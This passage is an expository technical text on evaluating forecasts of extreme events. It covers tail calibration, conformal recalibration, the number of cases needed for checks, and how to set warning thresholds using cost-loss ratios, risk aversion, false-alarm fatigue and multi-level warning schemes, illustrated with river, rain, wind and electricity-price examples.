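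A stricter standard, auto-calibration, requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is hard to check because forecasters rarely issue the same distribution twice. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) describes more practical checks that group cases by a single feature of the forecast. For example, on days when the forecast 99% quantile is near 5 m, the actual 99% quantile of the river's level should also be near 5 m. A reliability diagram plots the forecast value against the actual one, and the points should lie on the diagonal.

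### A useless quantile that passes the overall check

The river exceeds 4.2 m, its climatological 99% quantile, on 1% of days, so a forecaster who issued 4.2 m every day as the conditional 99% quantile would pass the overall check. Suppose the forecast mean is 3.5 m on one day in twenty and 2.2 m on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m throughout. The table shows the expected results over 10,000 days.

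| | Days | Days above the constant 4.2 m | Days above the conditional 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3.5 m | 500 | about 80 | 5 (above 5.13 m) |
| Mean 2.2 m | 9,500 | about 20 | 95 (above 3.83 m) |
| All days | 10,000 | about 100 | 100 |

The river exceeds both forecasts on the right total number of days, but it exceeds the constant one on 16% of high-water days and 0.2% of the others. The museum behind the 5.0 m levee has a cost-loss ratio of 1%, so it should move its collection when the 99% quantile is above 5.0 m. With a constant forecast of 4.2 m, it would never move the collection, even on high-water days, when the chance of flooding is 1.6%.

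Splitting the record into two groups reveals the problem, provided the forecaster defines the groups by what was known beforehand, such as upstream rain. Grouping days by how high the river rose would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

### How often and how far

Allen and colleagues split calibration for extremes into two parts. For a high level t, the occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above t divided by the number expected from the forecasts, which is the sum of their exceedance probabilities. The ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means that the event happened twice as often as forecast.

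The other part is severity, or how far the outcome goes above t when it passes it. For each such outcome y, the forecaster calculates an excess PIT,

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the probability that the forecast gave to an excess no larger than the one that occurred, given that the outcome passed t. If tomorrow's river peaks at 5.2 m, the excess PIT for the 5.0 m levee is 0.53, so the flood is close to the median of the floods that the forecast allowed for. Over many floods these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

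The excess PIT avoids a problem with comparing the forecast and actual chances that the excess stays below a fixed value, such as 1 m. As the threshold t rises, both chances approach zero if the tails are heavy, or one if the tails are lighter than exponential. The difference between them therefore vanishes even when the two tails are very different.

The combined ratio puts the two parts together:

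combined ratio at u = (number of outcomes above t with an excess PIT of at most u) / (expected number of outcomes above t)

A forecast is tail calibrated if this combined ratio approaches u, for every u between 0 and 1, as t rises towards the highest possible outcome. At u = 1 it is the occurrence ratio. Suppose the forecasts imply 20 expected floods and 20 occur, but only 5 of them have an excess PIT of 0.5 or less. The combined ratio at 0.5 is then 0.25 when it should be 0.5, because the floods were larger than forecast. It would also be 0.25 if only 10 floods had occurred and 5 of them had an excess PIT of 0.5 or less, so forecasters should also check the occurrence ratio and the excess PITs separately.

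A forecast can pass either part and fail the other. Suppose that, for each level above 4.5 m, a forecaster gives one-tenth of the correct chance that the river will exceed it. The forecast chance of exceeding 5.5 m, given that the river has exceeded 5.0 m, is still correct, because it is the ratio of two of these chances and the factor of ten cancels. The forecast therefore passes the severity check, although floods happen ten times as often as forecast.

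The opposite failure is Allen and colleagues' "misinformed forecaster". Each day's outcome follows an exponential distribution whose mean varies from day to day. The forecaster also issues an exponential distribution, but with a mean drawn independently from the same population. Averaged over many days, the forecast chance of passing any level is exactly right, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But the highest outcomes come mostly from days when the true mean is large, and on those days the forecast mean is no larger than usual. If the outcomes' overall distribution has a tail shape of 0.25, only about 14% of outcomes above its 99.9% quantile have an excess PIT below 0.5. At higher levels this share falls towards zero.

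A forecast can pass both parts without being informative. Allen and colleagues simulated a million cases and included a climatological forecaster, who issues the correct long-run distribution every time. This forecaster passed the combined check, but failed in the tail when the researchers split the cases into three groups by the information that determined each day's mean. A forecaster who used that information passed in every group.

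### Rain at 112 European stations

Allen and colleagues then applied these checks to one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, a total of 81,548 forecasts. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97%, 99% and 99.5% climatological quantiles, and compared four kinds of forecast:

| Forecast | Overall calibration | Calibration in the tail |
|---|---|---|
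| Raw 51-member European ensemble | Too narrow and too wet | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Ensemble smoothed with a logistic curve | Worse than the raw ensemble | Better than the raw ensemble, but still poor |
| EMOS with a logistic curve | Much better than the raw ensemble | Poor, because the tail is too light |
| EMOS with a generalised extreme value curve | Good | Good |

The logistic version of EMOS had a CRPS about 1% better than the extreme value version. A forecaster who chose between them on CRPS, or on CRPS and the usual PIT histogram, could easily have picked the logistic version, whose forecasts of heavy rain were unreliable.

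At 10 and 15 mm, statistical tests rejected every method except the extreme value version on both occurrence and severity. The extreme value version also failed some tests, with p-values at 5, 10 and 15 mm of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. Part of the rise in its severity p-value may reflect the smaller sample, since there were around 2,400 cases above 5 mm and only about 400 above 15 mm. The tests also treat all cases as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so they overstate the evidence against every method.

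### Training for the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to correct this kind of error during training. They added a penalty to the usual score:

average CRPS + γ × tail miscalibration

The second term measures how far the excess PIT values, multiplied by the occurrence ratio, are from a uniform distribution. The constant γ sets the weight of this term. An alternative version replaces this term with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

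Three models forecast wind speeds at 124 weather stations three days ahead, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, about the 97.5% climatological quantile. They were EMOS, a neural network that predicted the same kind of truncated Gaussian distribution, and a generative model that produced 250 possible wind speeds for each case. When trained on the CRPS alone, all three were fairly well calibrated overall but not in the tail. The table shows how the results on later data changed with γ = 5. Lower is better for every measure, so a minus sign means an improvement.

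| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative model | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

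The 187% increase looks large because EMOS had very little overall miscalibration to begin with. In absolute terms, its gain in the tail was larger than its loss elsewhere. Even so, the weighted CRPS seems the better first choice, because it removed almost half of the tail miscalibration in all three models while barely worsening the CRPS. The researchers also tried penalising only the severity part. This made the excess PIT values more even but severely worsened every other measure, because nothing then kept the exceedance probabilities right.

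The neural network was trained 100 times from different random starting points. The resulting networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were far off. Both added terms made the networks more alike. Those with the worst tails improved the most, while some that were already good became slightly worse. If a forecaster trains only one network and checks only its CRPS, the quality of its tail therefore depends partly on the random starting point.

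### Recalibrating with held-out data

Forecasters can also correct a finished model. Conformal prediction does this with cases that the model did not see in training, and it comes with a guarantee. For an upper quantile at level τ, it works as follows:

1. Train any quantile model on one part of the record, and hold out n other cases.
2. For each held-out case, calculate the outcome minus the forecast quantile.
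3. Sort these differences from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)τ, rounded up.
4. Add it to every future forecast.

With 999 held-out days and a level of 0.99, the position is 990, which holds the tenth-highest difference. If that difference is 12 cm, tomorrow's 99% quantile rises from 5.13 to 5.25 m.

The guarantee holds however bad the original model is, but it requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new difference is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no higher than the chosen one is at least τ.

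At level 0.999 with 999 held-out cases, the position is 999, so the correction is the largest difference in the list. With fewer cases, the position is past the end of the list and the corrected quantile is infinite. A finite quantile therefore needs at least 999 held-out days (2.7 years) at level 0.999 and 9,999 days (27 years) at level 0.9999. None of these days can be used to train the model.

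The guarantee is also an average over all possible held-out samples. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of results for individual samples. With 999 held-out cases and a level of 0.999, its formula implies a 14% chance that outcomes will exceed the corrected quantile more than twice as often as they should.

The guarantee of conformal prediction holds on average across all situations, not for each one separately. Conformal prediction would leave the constant 4.2 m forecast almost unchanged, because the river already exceeds that level on 1% of days.

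Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, found that forecasts of hourly British electricity prices for 2025 could be well calibrated overall but unreliable when prices were high. A neural network's 90% intervals contained the price in 89.5% of all hours, but in only 6 of the 52 hours when it was above £200 per megawatt-hour. Conformal recalibration on the latest 60 days raised overall coverage to 90.0%, but the intervals still covered only 10 of the 52 expensive hours. A quantile regression forest, which can reproduce price spikes from its training data, covered 37.

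Because of the forecaster's dilemma, even a perfect forecast would cover less than 90% of those 52 hours. But the forest was also better at the 95% quantile when scored over all hours, with a pinball loss of 1.22 compared with 1.39 for the network. A weighted combination of the two, estimated by quantile regression, reduced the loss to 1.15. The recalibration moved the upper ends of all the intervals on a given day by the same amount, so it could not widen them only for the hours when a spike was likely. The forest helped because it added information about when spikes were likely.

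Results for weather are similar. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) used a version of conformal prediction that updates its correction as new outcomes arrive. This improved the coverage of AI ensembles, but left some of the error for extreme temperatures and barely helped with extreme rain.

Forecasters can recalibrate the range of outcomes that matters separately from the rest. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the outcomes into ranges and use past outcomes in each range to correct the shape of the forecast there. They then rescale the probability of each range to match how often outcomes fall in it. For negative electricity prices in Germany, their method lowered the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.005, while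 ordinary recalibration left it at 0.064. But the CRPS, where lower is better, rose from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour. The method guarantees calibration only on the data used to fit it, and it needs enough past events. Prices were negative in about 1.9% of hours, so the six months of data behind each correction would contain around 80 such hours. An event with a base rate of 0.1% would occur in about four.

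Pasche and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto tail to the differences to handle levels beyond the held-out data. To be cautious, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the correction. The method gives finite quantiles at any level, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

They tested it on the Aare at Bern with ten years of held-out data and 38 years of test data. The river is seasonal, so its days are not exchangeable, and they gave more weight to held-out days from the same time of year. Ordinary conformal prediction made coverage worse at some moderately high levels and gave infinite quantiles at the two highest. The new method met its target at every level for every model they tried. This is weak evidence at the highest level, 0.9999, because the river should exceed that quantile only 1.4 times in 38 years. Even if the river exceeded the estimated quantile twice as often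 as it should, the estimate would still meet the target in almost a quarter of such tests. In their simulations, the method was often more cautious than necessary, so a user would pay for some unneeded protection.

### How many forecasts a check needs

In 1,000 forecasts, the river should exceed a correct 0.99 quantile 10 times on average. The count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, and falls between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, so a simple check is to accept any count in that range. Suppose a forecaster mistakenly issues the 0.98 quantile (4.94 m for tomorrow) as the 0.99 quantile every time. The river should then exceed it 20 times on average, but there is still about a one in five chance that the count is 16 or less and the forecasts pass the check. If the river instead exceeds the issued quantile only half as often as it should, the forecasts pass almost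 three times out of four.

| Quantile level | Expected count in 1,000 forecasts | Standard deviation | Forecasts needed for a 20% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 9.5 | 900 (2.5 years) |
| 0.99 | 10 | 3.1 | 9,900 (27 years) |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1.0 | 99,900 (274 years) |

The last column shows how many independent daily forecasts are needed for two standard deviations to equal 20% of the expected count. The same arithmetic applies to exceedance probabilities. Among 500 days with a 2% forecast, 10 floods are expected, again with a standard deviation of about 3. Checking each season separately takes four times as long.

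Pooling many sites is the usual way to get more cases. A single European station would have had about four days above 15 mm in the two years of the rain study, too few to judge any forecast, while all 112 together had about 400. But nearby stations often get the same storm. If the average correlation between exceedances at different stations is 0.1, the variance of the total is about 12 times (1 + 111 × 0.1) what it would be if the stations were independent. The 112 stations then provide only about as much information as nine independent ones.

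Wessel, Spuler and colleagues allowed for correlation between nearby days and between locations when they calculated the uncertainty in their global heat scores. They resampled blocks of five consecutive days and kept all the locations together. They also used local thresholds, so extremes were equally rare at every location. Pooling locations can still hide errors that cancel. For example, if the river exceeds the forecast 0.99 quantile on 0.5% of days at half of the sites and on 1.5% at the other half, the pooled rate is the expected 1%, and the forecasts look perfectly calibrated at that quantile.

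Forecasters can also check lower levels, where there are more events, and look for a trend. In the global heat forecasts, the occurrence ratio for the physics-based ensemble was 1.14 at the 90% climatological quantile and 1.48 for records. With EMOS, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.72. Checking only the 90% level would have shown the direction of both errors for records but less than half their size.

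## Setting alerts to a user's tolerance for risk

Most alarms for a rare event can be false even when the forecast probabilities are calibrated. The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on the user, so the best probability threshold for raising an alarm does too.

### How often an alarm is right

The warning system discussed earlier had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for an event with a base rate of 1%, so only 14% of its warnings were right. Raising the hit rate to 90% increases this share only to 15%, because days without an event still produce 495 false alarms for every 90 hits.

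At a base rate of 1%, the odds of the event before an alarm are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (90% / 5% = 18), so they become 18 to 99. At a base rate of 0.1%, less than 2% of the same system's alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% while still catching 90% of events.

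An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be valuable, because the chance of the event on a day without an alarm is only 0.1%. Acting on the alarm makes sense for anyone whose cost-loss ratio is between these two figures.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Lowering the alarm probability catches more events and produces more false alarms. The next table shows this trade-off for an event with a base rate of 1%, when the outcome is Gaussian and a calibrated forecast explains three-quarters of its variance. The last column is the total cost to a user who can pay €10,000 to avoid a loss of €100,000. Without warnings, 1,000 events would cost this user €100 million.

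| Alarm probability | Misses per 1,000 events | False alarms per 1,000 events | Share of alarms that are right | Cost per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 8,000 | 11% | €94 million |
| 5% | 155 | 3,280 | 20% | €57 million |
| 10% | 265 | 1,850 | 28% | €52 million |
| 25% | 500 | 580 | 46% | €61 million |
| 50% | 755 | 115 | 68% | €79 million |

The cost is lowest when the alarm probability equals the user's cost-loss ratio of 10%. It changes little between alarm probabilities of 5% and 10%, so a user who knows the ratio only roughly does not lose much.

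Suppose the supplier sets the alarm at 10% and sends out only "alarm" or "no alarm". Another user can avoid the same loss for €1,000, which is 1% of the loss. Following these alarms would cost that user €29 million per 1,000 events, compared with €13 million for alarms set at 1%. If the supplier sent the probabilities, the user could quickly switch to a 1% threshold. Without them, the user can't tell whether a day without an alarm has a 9% chance or a 0.01% chance of the event, and can only follow the alarms, act every day or never act.

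### Scores that set the wrong alarm point

Suppliers often choose the alarm probability that gives the best score on past data. The Peirce score of a calibrated forecast is highest when the alarm probability equals the base rate, whatever the user's costs. In the table, that is the 1% row, which has a Peirce score of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the 10% row. But the user with a ratio of 10% would save €6 million by following the 1% alarms and €48 million by following the 10% alarms.

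*Self-Adaptive Quantiles for Precipitation Forecasting* (2025) turns the Peirce optimum into a forecast in millimetres. This "crossing-point quantile" is the crossing point described earlier, the amount at which today's chance of more rain equals the long-run chance. Suppose it rains on 40% of days, with an average of 5 mm on a wet day, and today's forecast is an 80% chance of rain, with an average of 4 mm if it is wet. If the amounts follow exponential distributions, the long-run chance and today's chance of more than 13.9 mm are both 2.5%. Today's chance is higher than the long-run chance only for amounts below 13.9 mm. A user who warns only if the hazard threshold is below 13.9 mm therefore makes the Peirce-optimal decision, whatever the threshold is.

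The paper tests this on daily rain in France over the summers of 2022 to 2024, using the European Centre's ensemble. After calibration, the crossing-point quantile had a better Peirce score than the ensemble's mean, its maximum, a single run, and the quantile-based forecast that Météo-France uses. But it was the most valuable only for users whose cost-loss ratio was near the base rate. The ensemble maximum was better for very low ratios, and the mean and the Météo-France quantile were better for high ones. The crossing-point quantile also predicts heavy rain more often than it occurs. In the example, it gives 13.9 mm on a day when the average forecast is 3.2 mm, which would mislead anyone who read it as the expected rainfall.

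*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) explains that other popular measures have similar problems. The critical success index divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. A forecaster with an index of S maximises it by warning when the probability is above S/(1 + S), which is 33% for an index of 0.5 and 20% for an index of 0.25. The index therefore encourages less skilful forecasters to warn at lower probabilities. Forecasts are usually less skilful at longer lead times, so it also encourages early warnings at lower probabilities than late ones.

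Targets can lead to stranger warning decisions. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims each year for its fire-weather warnings to have a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false-alarm ratio of at most 0.4 in each region. Taggart and colleagues, who work there, calculate that with calibrated Gaussian forecasts, forecasters can reasonably start the year by warning when the probability of an event is about 30% or higher. But if a region has a comfortable hit rate and too many false alarms near the end of the year, its forecasters can best meet the target by warning only when an event is almost certain.

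### Users who fear large losses

The cost-loss rule assumes risk-neutral users, but many people would pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, describe such users with a standard function from economics, in which the pain of losing an amount x grows in proportion to e^(Ax) − 1. The constant A measures risk aversion. Acting costs C for certain, and waiting costs L with probability q, so acting is better when

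e^(AC) − 1 < q(e^(AL) − 1).

The best alarm probability is therefore

(e^(AC) − 1)/(e^(AL) − 1),

which is close to C/L when A is near zero and falls as A increases.

The car dealer behind the 5.0 m levee can spend €4,000 to avoid a loss of €200,000. The next table illustrates A by showing how much the dealer would pay to avoid a coin toss that could cost €200,000.

| Dealer's attitude | Would pay to escape the coin toss | Alarm probability | Equivalent quantile level |
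|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | €100,000 | 2.0% | 0.980 |
| Slightly risk-averse | €112,000 | 1.5% | 0.985 |
| Strongly risk-averse | €143,000 | 0.6% | 0.994 |

With a 1.6% chance of flooding, a risk-neutral dealer leaves the cars where they are, but even slight risk aversion justifies moving them. Risk aversion also means relying on a higher quantile, which is harder to estimate.

Matte and colleagues examined what this means for flood managers on the Montmorency River in Quebec. They compared three forecasts of river flow for 2011–2014, up to five days ahead. The simplest took a single forecast and added a spread based on past errors. The other two used an ensemble of weather forecasts and had a better CRPS beyond 18 hours ahead. But for a strongly risk-averse manager, the simplest forecast was worth more. The ensembles often included a few very high flows that never occurred, and the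 manager kept spending money to prepare for them.

All three systems predicted floods too often, and the researchers did not recalibrate them, so better calibration might reverse the ranking. There were also only 36 flood days in the four years. Even so, the study shows why calibration in the tail matters most to cautious users. The researchers could not measure how cautious the real managers were. In their reply to reviewers, *List of changes*, they recall that the city's public security official repeatedly worried about deaths from flooding, though the river had never caused any.

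In *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) similarly criticise the usual measure of forecast value for covering only yes-or-no decisions by risk-neutral users.

A user can also be neutral about risk on any one day but worry about a very bad month. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studies the total loss over 30 daily forecasts of an event with a base rate of 1 in 30. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, and the hit rate rises with the false-alarm rate along a fixed ROC curve. The expected total loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 0.08, while value-at-risk, here a high quantile of the monthly total, is lowest at 0.23. The next table uses the same assumptions, with the loss from one unprotected event set at 1.

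| | No warnings | Lowest expected loss | Lowest value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Warnings per month | 0 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Expected total loss | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Chance of two or more misses | 26% | 10% | 3% |

A user who minimises value-at-risk gives up almost all of the average saving. In return, the chance of two or more unprotected events in a month falls from 10% to 3%. If the warnings come from calibrated probabilities, this user should lower the probability that triggers an alarm from 10% to about 3.5%.

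Stephenson also considers increasingly rare events. Warnings lower a user's expected loss only if the share that are right is above the user's cost-loss ratio, so a user with a ratio of 10% benefits on average only if there are fewer than ten warnings per hit. Hit rates usually fall towards zero as events become more extreme. Once the hit rate is below 10%, warnings lower this user's expected loss only if they are rarer than the events. A user who wants to avoid very large totals can accept more warnings. Stephenson assumes that the days are independent, but storms and heatwaves often last several days. This clustering generally makes the total more variable, which strengthens the case for extra warnings.

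### When people stop listening

People may also ignore warnings after too many false alarms, which is a reason to require a higher probability before raising an alarm. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to a cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Most of his cries may then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three false alarms.

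To model this, Roulston and Smith let the share of people who act on a warning depend on the alarm probability p. In their simplest case the share equals p, the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and protection costs almost nothing. The share of events that follow a warning is then 1 − p², and people act on a share p of those warnings, so the damage prevented is proportional to

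p(1 − p²).

This is largest when p = 1/√3, or 58%, which is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then required for its early warnings of severe weather. The usual rule would put the alarm probability near zero, and people would ignore the warnings.

They also consider more tolerant users, for whom the share that responds is p^λ, where λ measures intolerance of false alarms. For a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the largest gain comes when λ is about 0.2. About 40% of people then respond to warnings issued at 1%, and 79% to warnings issued at 30%. The best alarm probability is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half.

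These results do not justify a 60% rule for rare disasters, because they assume forecast probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which describe an event that happens half the time. When Roulston and Smith made high probabilities rare, a 60% alarm threshold was best only for users who were very intolerant of false alarms, with λ perhaps above 3, and it reduced costs by less than 5%. Such users respond only when the event is nearly certain, and forecasts of rare events seldom give such high probabilities.

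Roulston and Smith assumed the link between alarm probability and compliance instead of measuring it, and they acknowledge that it is poorly understood. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which false alarms moderately reduced trust, but including a well-explained probability had a larger positive effect. If that holds for real warnings, adding the probability may be a better remedy than warning less often. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* accounts for both the decline in trust after repeated false alarms and the losses that build up when extremes come close together. It finds that forecast value depends heavily on the assumptions made about this compounding.

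Withdrawn warnings can harm trust too. In an example from Taggart and colleagues, forecasters warn of more than 50 mm of rain one day ahead if the chance is above 25%, and can also warn two days ahead. The example treats withdrawing an early warning as 15 times as bad as failing to give one. On Australian data, the best minimum probability for issuing the two-day warning was 35% for one forecasting system and 40% for another.

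### Warnings with several levels

Many services issue more than one level of warning. Taggart and colleagues designed the FIRM ("fixed risk multicategorical") score so that forecasters get the best expected score by using the same probability cutoff for an alarm at every level. The service chooses the hazard thresholds, a weight for each one, and a number α that sets how heavily misses count relative to false alarms. For each threshold, a miss earns a penalty of α times the weight, and a false alarm earns 1 − α times the weight. The score is the sum of these penalties.

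In their example, rain above 50 mm is "heavy" and rain above 100 mm is "very heavy". These thresholds have weights of 1 and 4. Setting α to 0.75 makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Below 50 mm observed | Heavy rain observed | Very heavy rain observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain warning | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy rain warning | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

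Suppose the chance of more than 50 mm is 35% and the chance of more than 100 mm is 15%. The expected penalty is 0.71 for no warning, 0.61 for a heavy rain warning and 1.01 for a very heavy rain warning, so the forecaster should warn of heavy rain. The forecaster can reach the same decision more simply by issuing the highest warning level that the rain has more than a 25% chance of reaching. Because probability and quantile rules are equivalent, this is the level that contains the 0.75 quantile. The weights do not affect the choice, but they determine which mistakes count most when the service compares forecasting systems.

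Taggart and colleagues used this score to compare two Australian systems at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The official forecasts, which meteorologists adjust by hand, scored 0.0074, and an automated system scored nearly the same, 0.0072. The official forecasts led to about twice as many warnings, 877 against 433, and missed 13 of the 114 cases of very heavy rain, while the automated system missed 37. Because both systems produced probabilities, the researchers could also look for better alarm points. The best alarm probability was 34% for the official forecasts, which overstated the risk of heavy rain, and 16% for the automated ones, which understated it. Using these values improved the scores by 7% and 3%, but those gains may be slightly optimistic because the researchers found the values on the same data they used for scoring.

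A version of the score reduces the penalty for a wrong forecast when the outcome is close to the threshold, such as 51 mm of rain against a threshold of 50 mm. The best decision then depends on how far the rainfall is likely to be from the threshold, as well as on how likely it is to exceed it.

Using one alarm probability for every level assumes that a miss is equally bad relative to a false alarm at every level. Taggart and Wilke (2025) drop this assumption in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. A risk matrix is a grid of severity against certainty, with a warning colour in each cell. The forecaster judges how likely the outcome is to reach each severity level, which selects a cell for that level, and the service issues the highest warning among the selected cells. They illustrate the method with an imaginary river town.

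| Warning | River level | Consequence | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 m | Causeway floods | 1 | 50% |
| Orange | 4 m | School closes | 3 | 25% |
| Red | 6 m | Floodwater isolates a third of the town | 4 | 20% |

If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, an alert should go out once the probability of the event reaches 1/(1 + k). Under the Gaussian forecast used throughout, the river has a 76% chance of passing 3 m, a 24% chance of passing 4 m and a 0.02% chance of passing 6 m. The town would issue a Yellow Warning, but the forecast falls just short of an Orange one.

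The severity levels have to be nested, so that "moderate or worse" includes the severe and extreme outcomes. Taggart and Wilke illustrate the problem with separate categories using a service that issues a Yellow Warning if any single category has at least a 10% chance. The service would warn for an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, but not for a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, which adds up to a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. The UK Met Office's published matrix appears to use separate categories in this way. It also colours some of its lowest-likelihood cells yellow, which, taken literally, would mean a permanent warning. Taggart and Wilke note that the Met Office avoids these problems to some extent in practice.

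They tried the method on the rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in Queensland on 17 December 2023, using 177 rain gauges. The European Centre's 51-member ensemble did better than a smaller Australian ensemble and a single high-resolution forecast. The single forecast can give only probabilities of 0% or 100%, and on the day its warnings scored worse than never warning. All three mostly missed the heavy rain on one stretch of coast. One day's rain is not enough to show which system is best, but it shows why a risk matrix needs forecasts that can give probabilities between 0% and 100%.

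### Whose losses the warning reflects

A service can also use an explicit table of losses to choose the warning with the lowest expected loss. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) did this for rain in Devon, England, in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*. They divided 12-hour rainfall into four categories, with boundaries at 18, 25 and 30 mm, and wrote one loss table for a typical user and another for the forecaster. The user's losses are the cost of protection plus any remaining damage. The forecaster's losses represent embarrassment, which is zero when the warning matches the weather. A red warning before very light rain gives the user a loss of 25 points and the forecaster a loss of 70.

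Suppose the chances of the four categories, from lightest to heaviest, are 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. The tables then give these expected losses:

| Warning | User's expected loss | Forecaster's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 42.8 | 29 |
| Yellow | 24.6 | 25 |
| Amber | 21.5 | 29 |
| Red | 25.0 | 45 |

The user would want an amber warning, but the forecaster would prefer a yellow one. They agree on the chance of heavy rain, so a better forecast would not remove the disagreement.

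Economou and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the winter of 2012–13 and tested the rules on the following winter. Under the forecaster's loss table, the forecast probabilities never justified a red warning. The Met Office's automated tool, which suggests warnings to its forecasters, behaved much like the forecaster's rule and produced only one red warning all winter. The tool treats the share of ensemble members in each category as that category's probability. These shares overstated the chance of the heaviest rain and led to higher losses than recalibrated probabilities did.

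This doesn't prove that the Met Office warned too rarely, because the loss tables were hypothetical, the study covered one county, and human forecasters made the final decisions. But the tool has no stated losses to examine, while a user who disagrees with the Devon tables can change the numbers and see which warnings result.

### What each design needs, and the case for one public threshold

The designs differ in what they require from the forecaster.

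| Warning design | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|
| One hazard threshold and one alarm probability | One exceedance probability or one conditional quantile |
| One hazard threshold, with each user choosing the alarm probability | One exceedance probability |
| Several levels with the same alarm probability (basic FIRM) | One conditional quantile, or an exceedance probability at each level |
| Several levels with different alarm probabilities (risk matrix) | An exceedance probability at each level |
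| Loss table | The probability of every category |
| Reduced penalties for near misses, or a choice of how much to spend | Usually a full predictive distribution |

The basic FIRM design suits quantile regression because a single model for the 0.75 quantile can set any number of warning levels. With threshold models, the service would need a separate model for each level.

A public service usually can't tailor its warnings to every household, and it has good reasons to announce a single hazard threshold and alarm probability. The message is simple, and people can connect it with a specific action. A published rule also makes the service accountable. Taggart and Wilke point out that under a vague rule, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warnings, and nobody can properly check afterwards whether either was right. Some protection also works only if people act together.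 A school, its bus company and the parents all need to know whether the school will close, and Roulston and Smith note that people's decision to evacuate may depend on what their neighbours do.

The drawback is that the service has to choose the costs and the tolerance for false alarms for everyone. It can limit the harm by publishing the probability next to the warning, so a hospital can act earlier than the public and a business with expensive precautions can wait. Economou and colleagues also suggest that users could enter their own losses on a website once, then receive text message warnings based on the same forecast probabilities as everyone else's.
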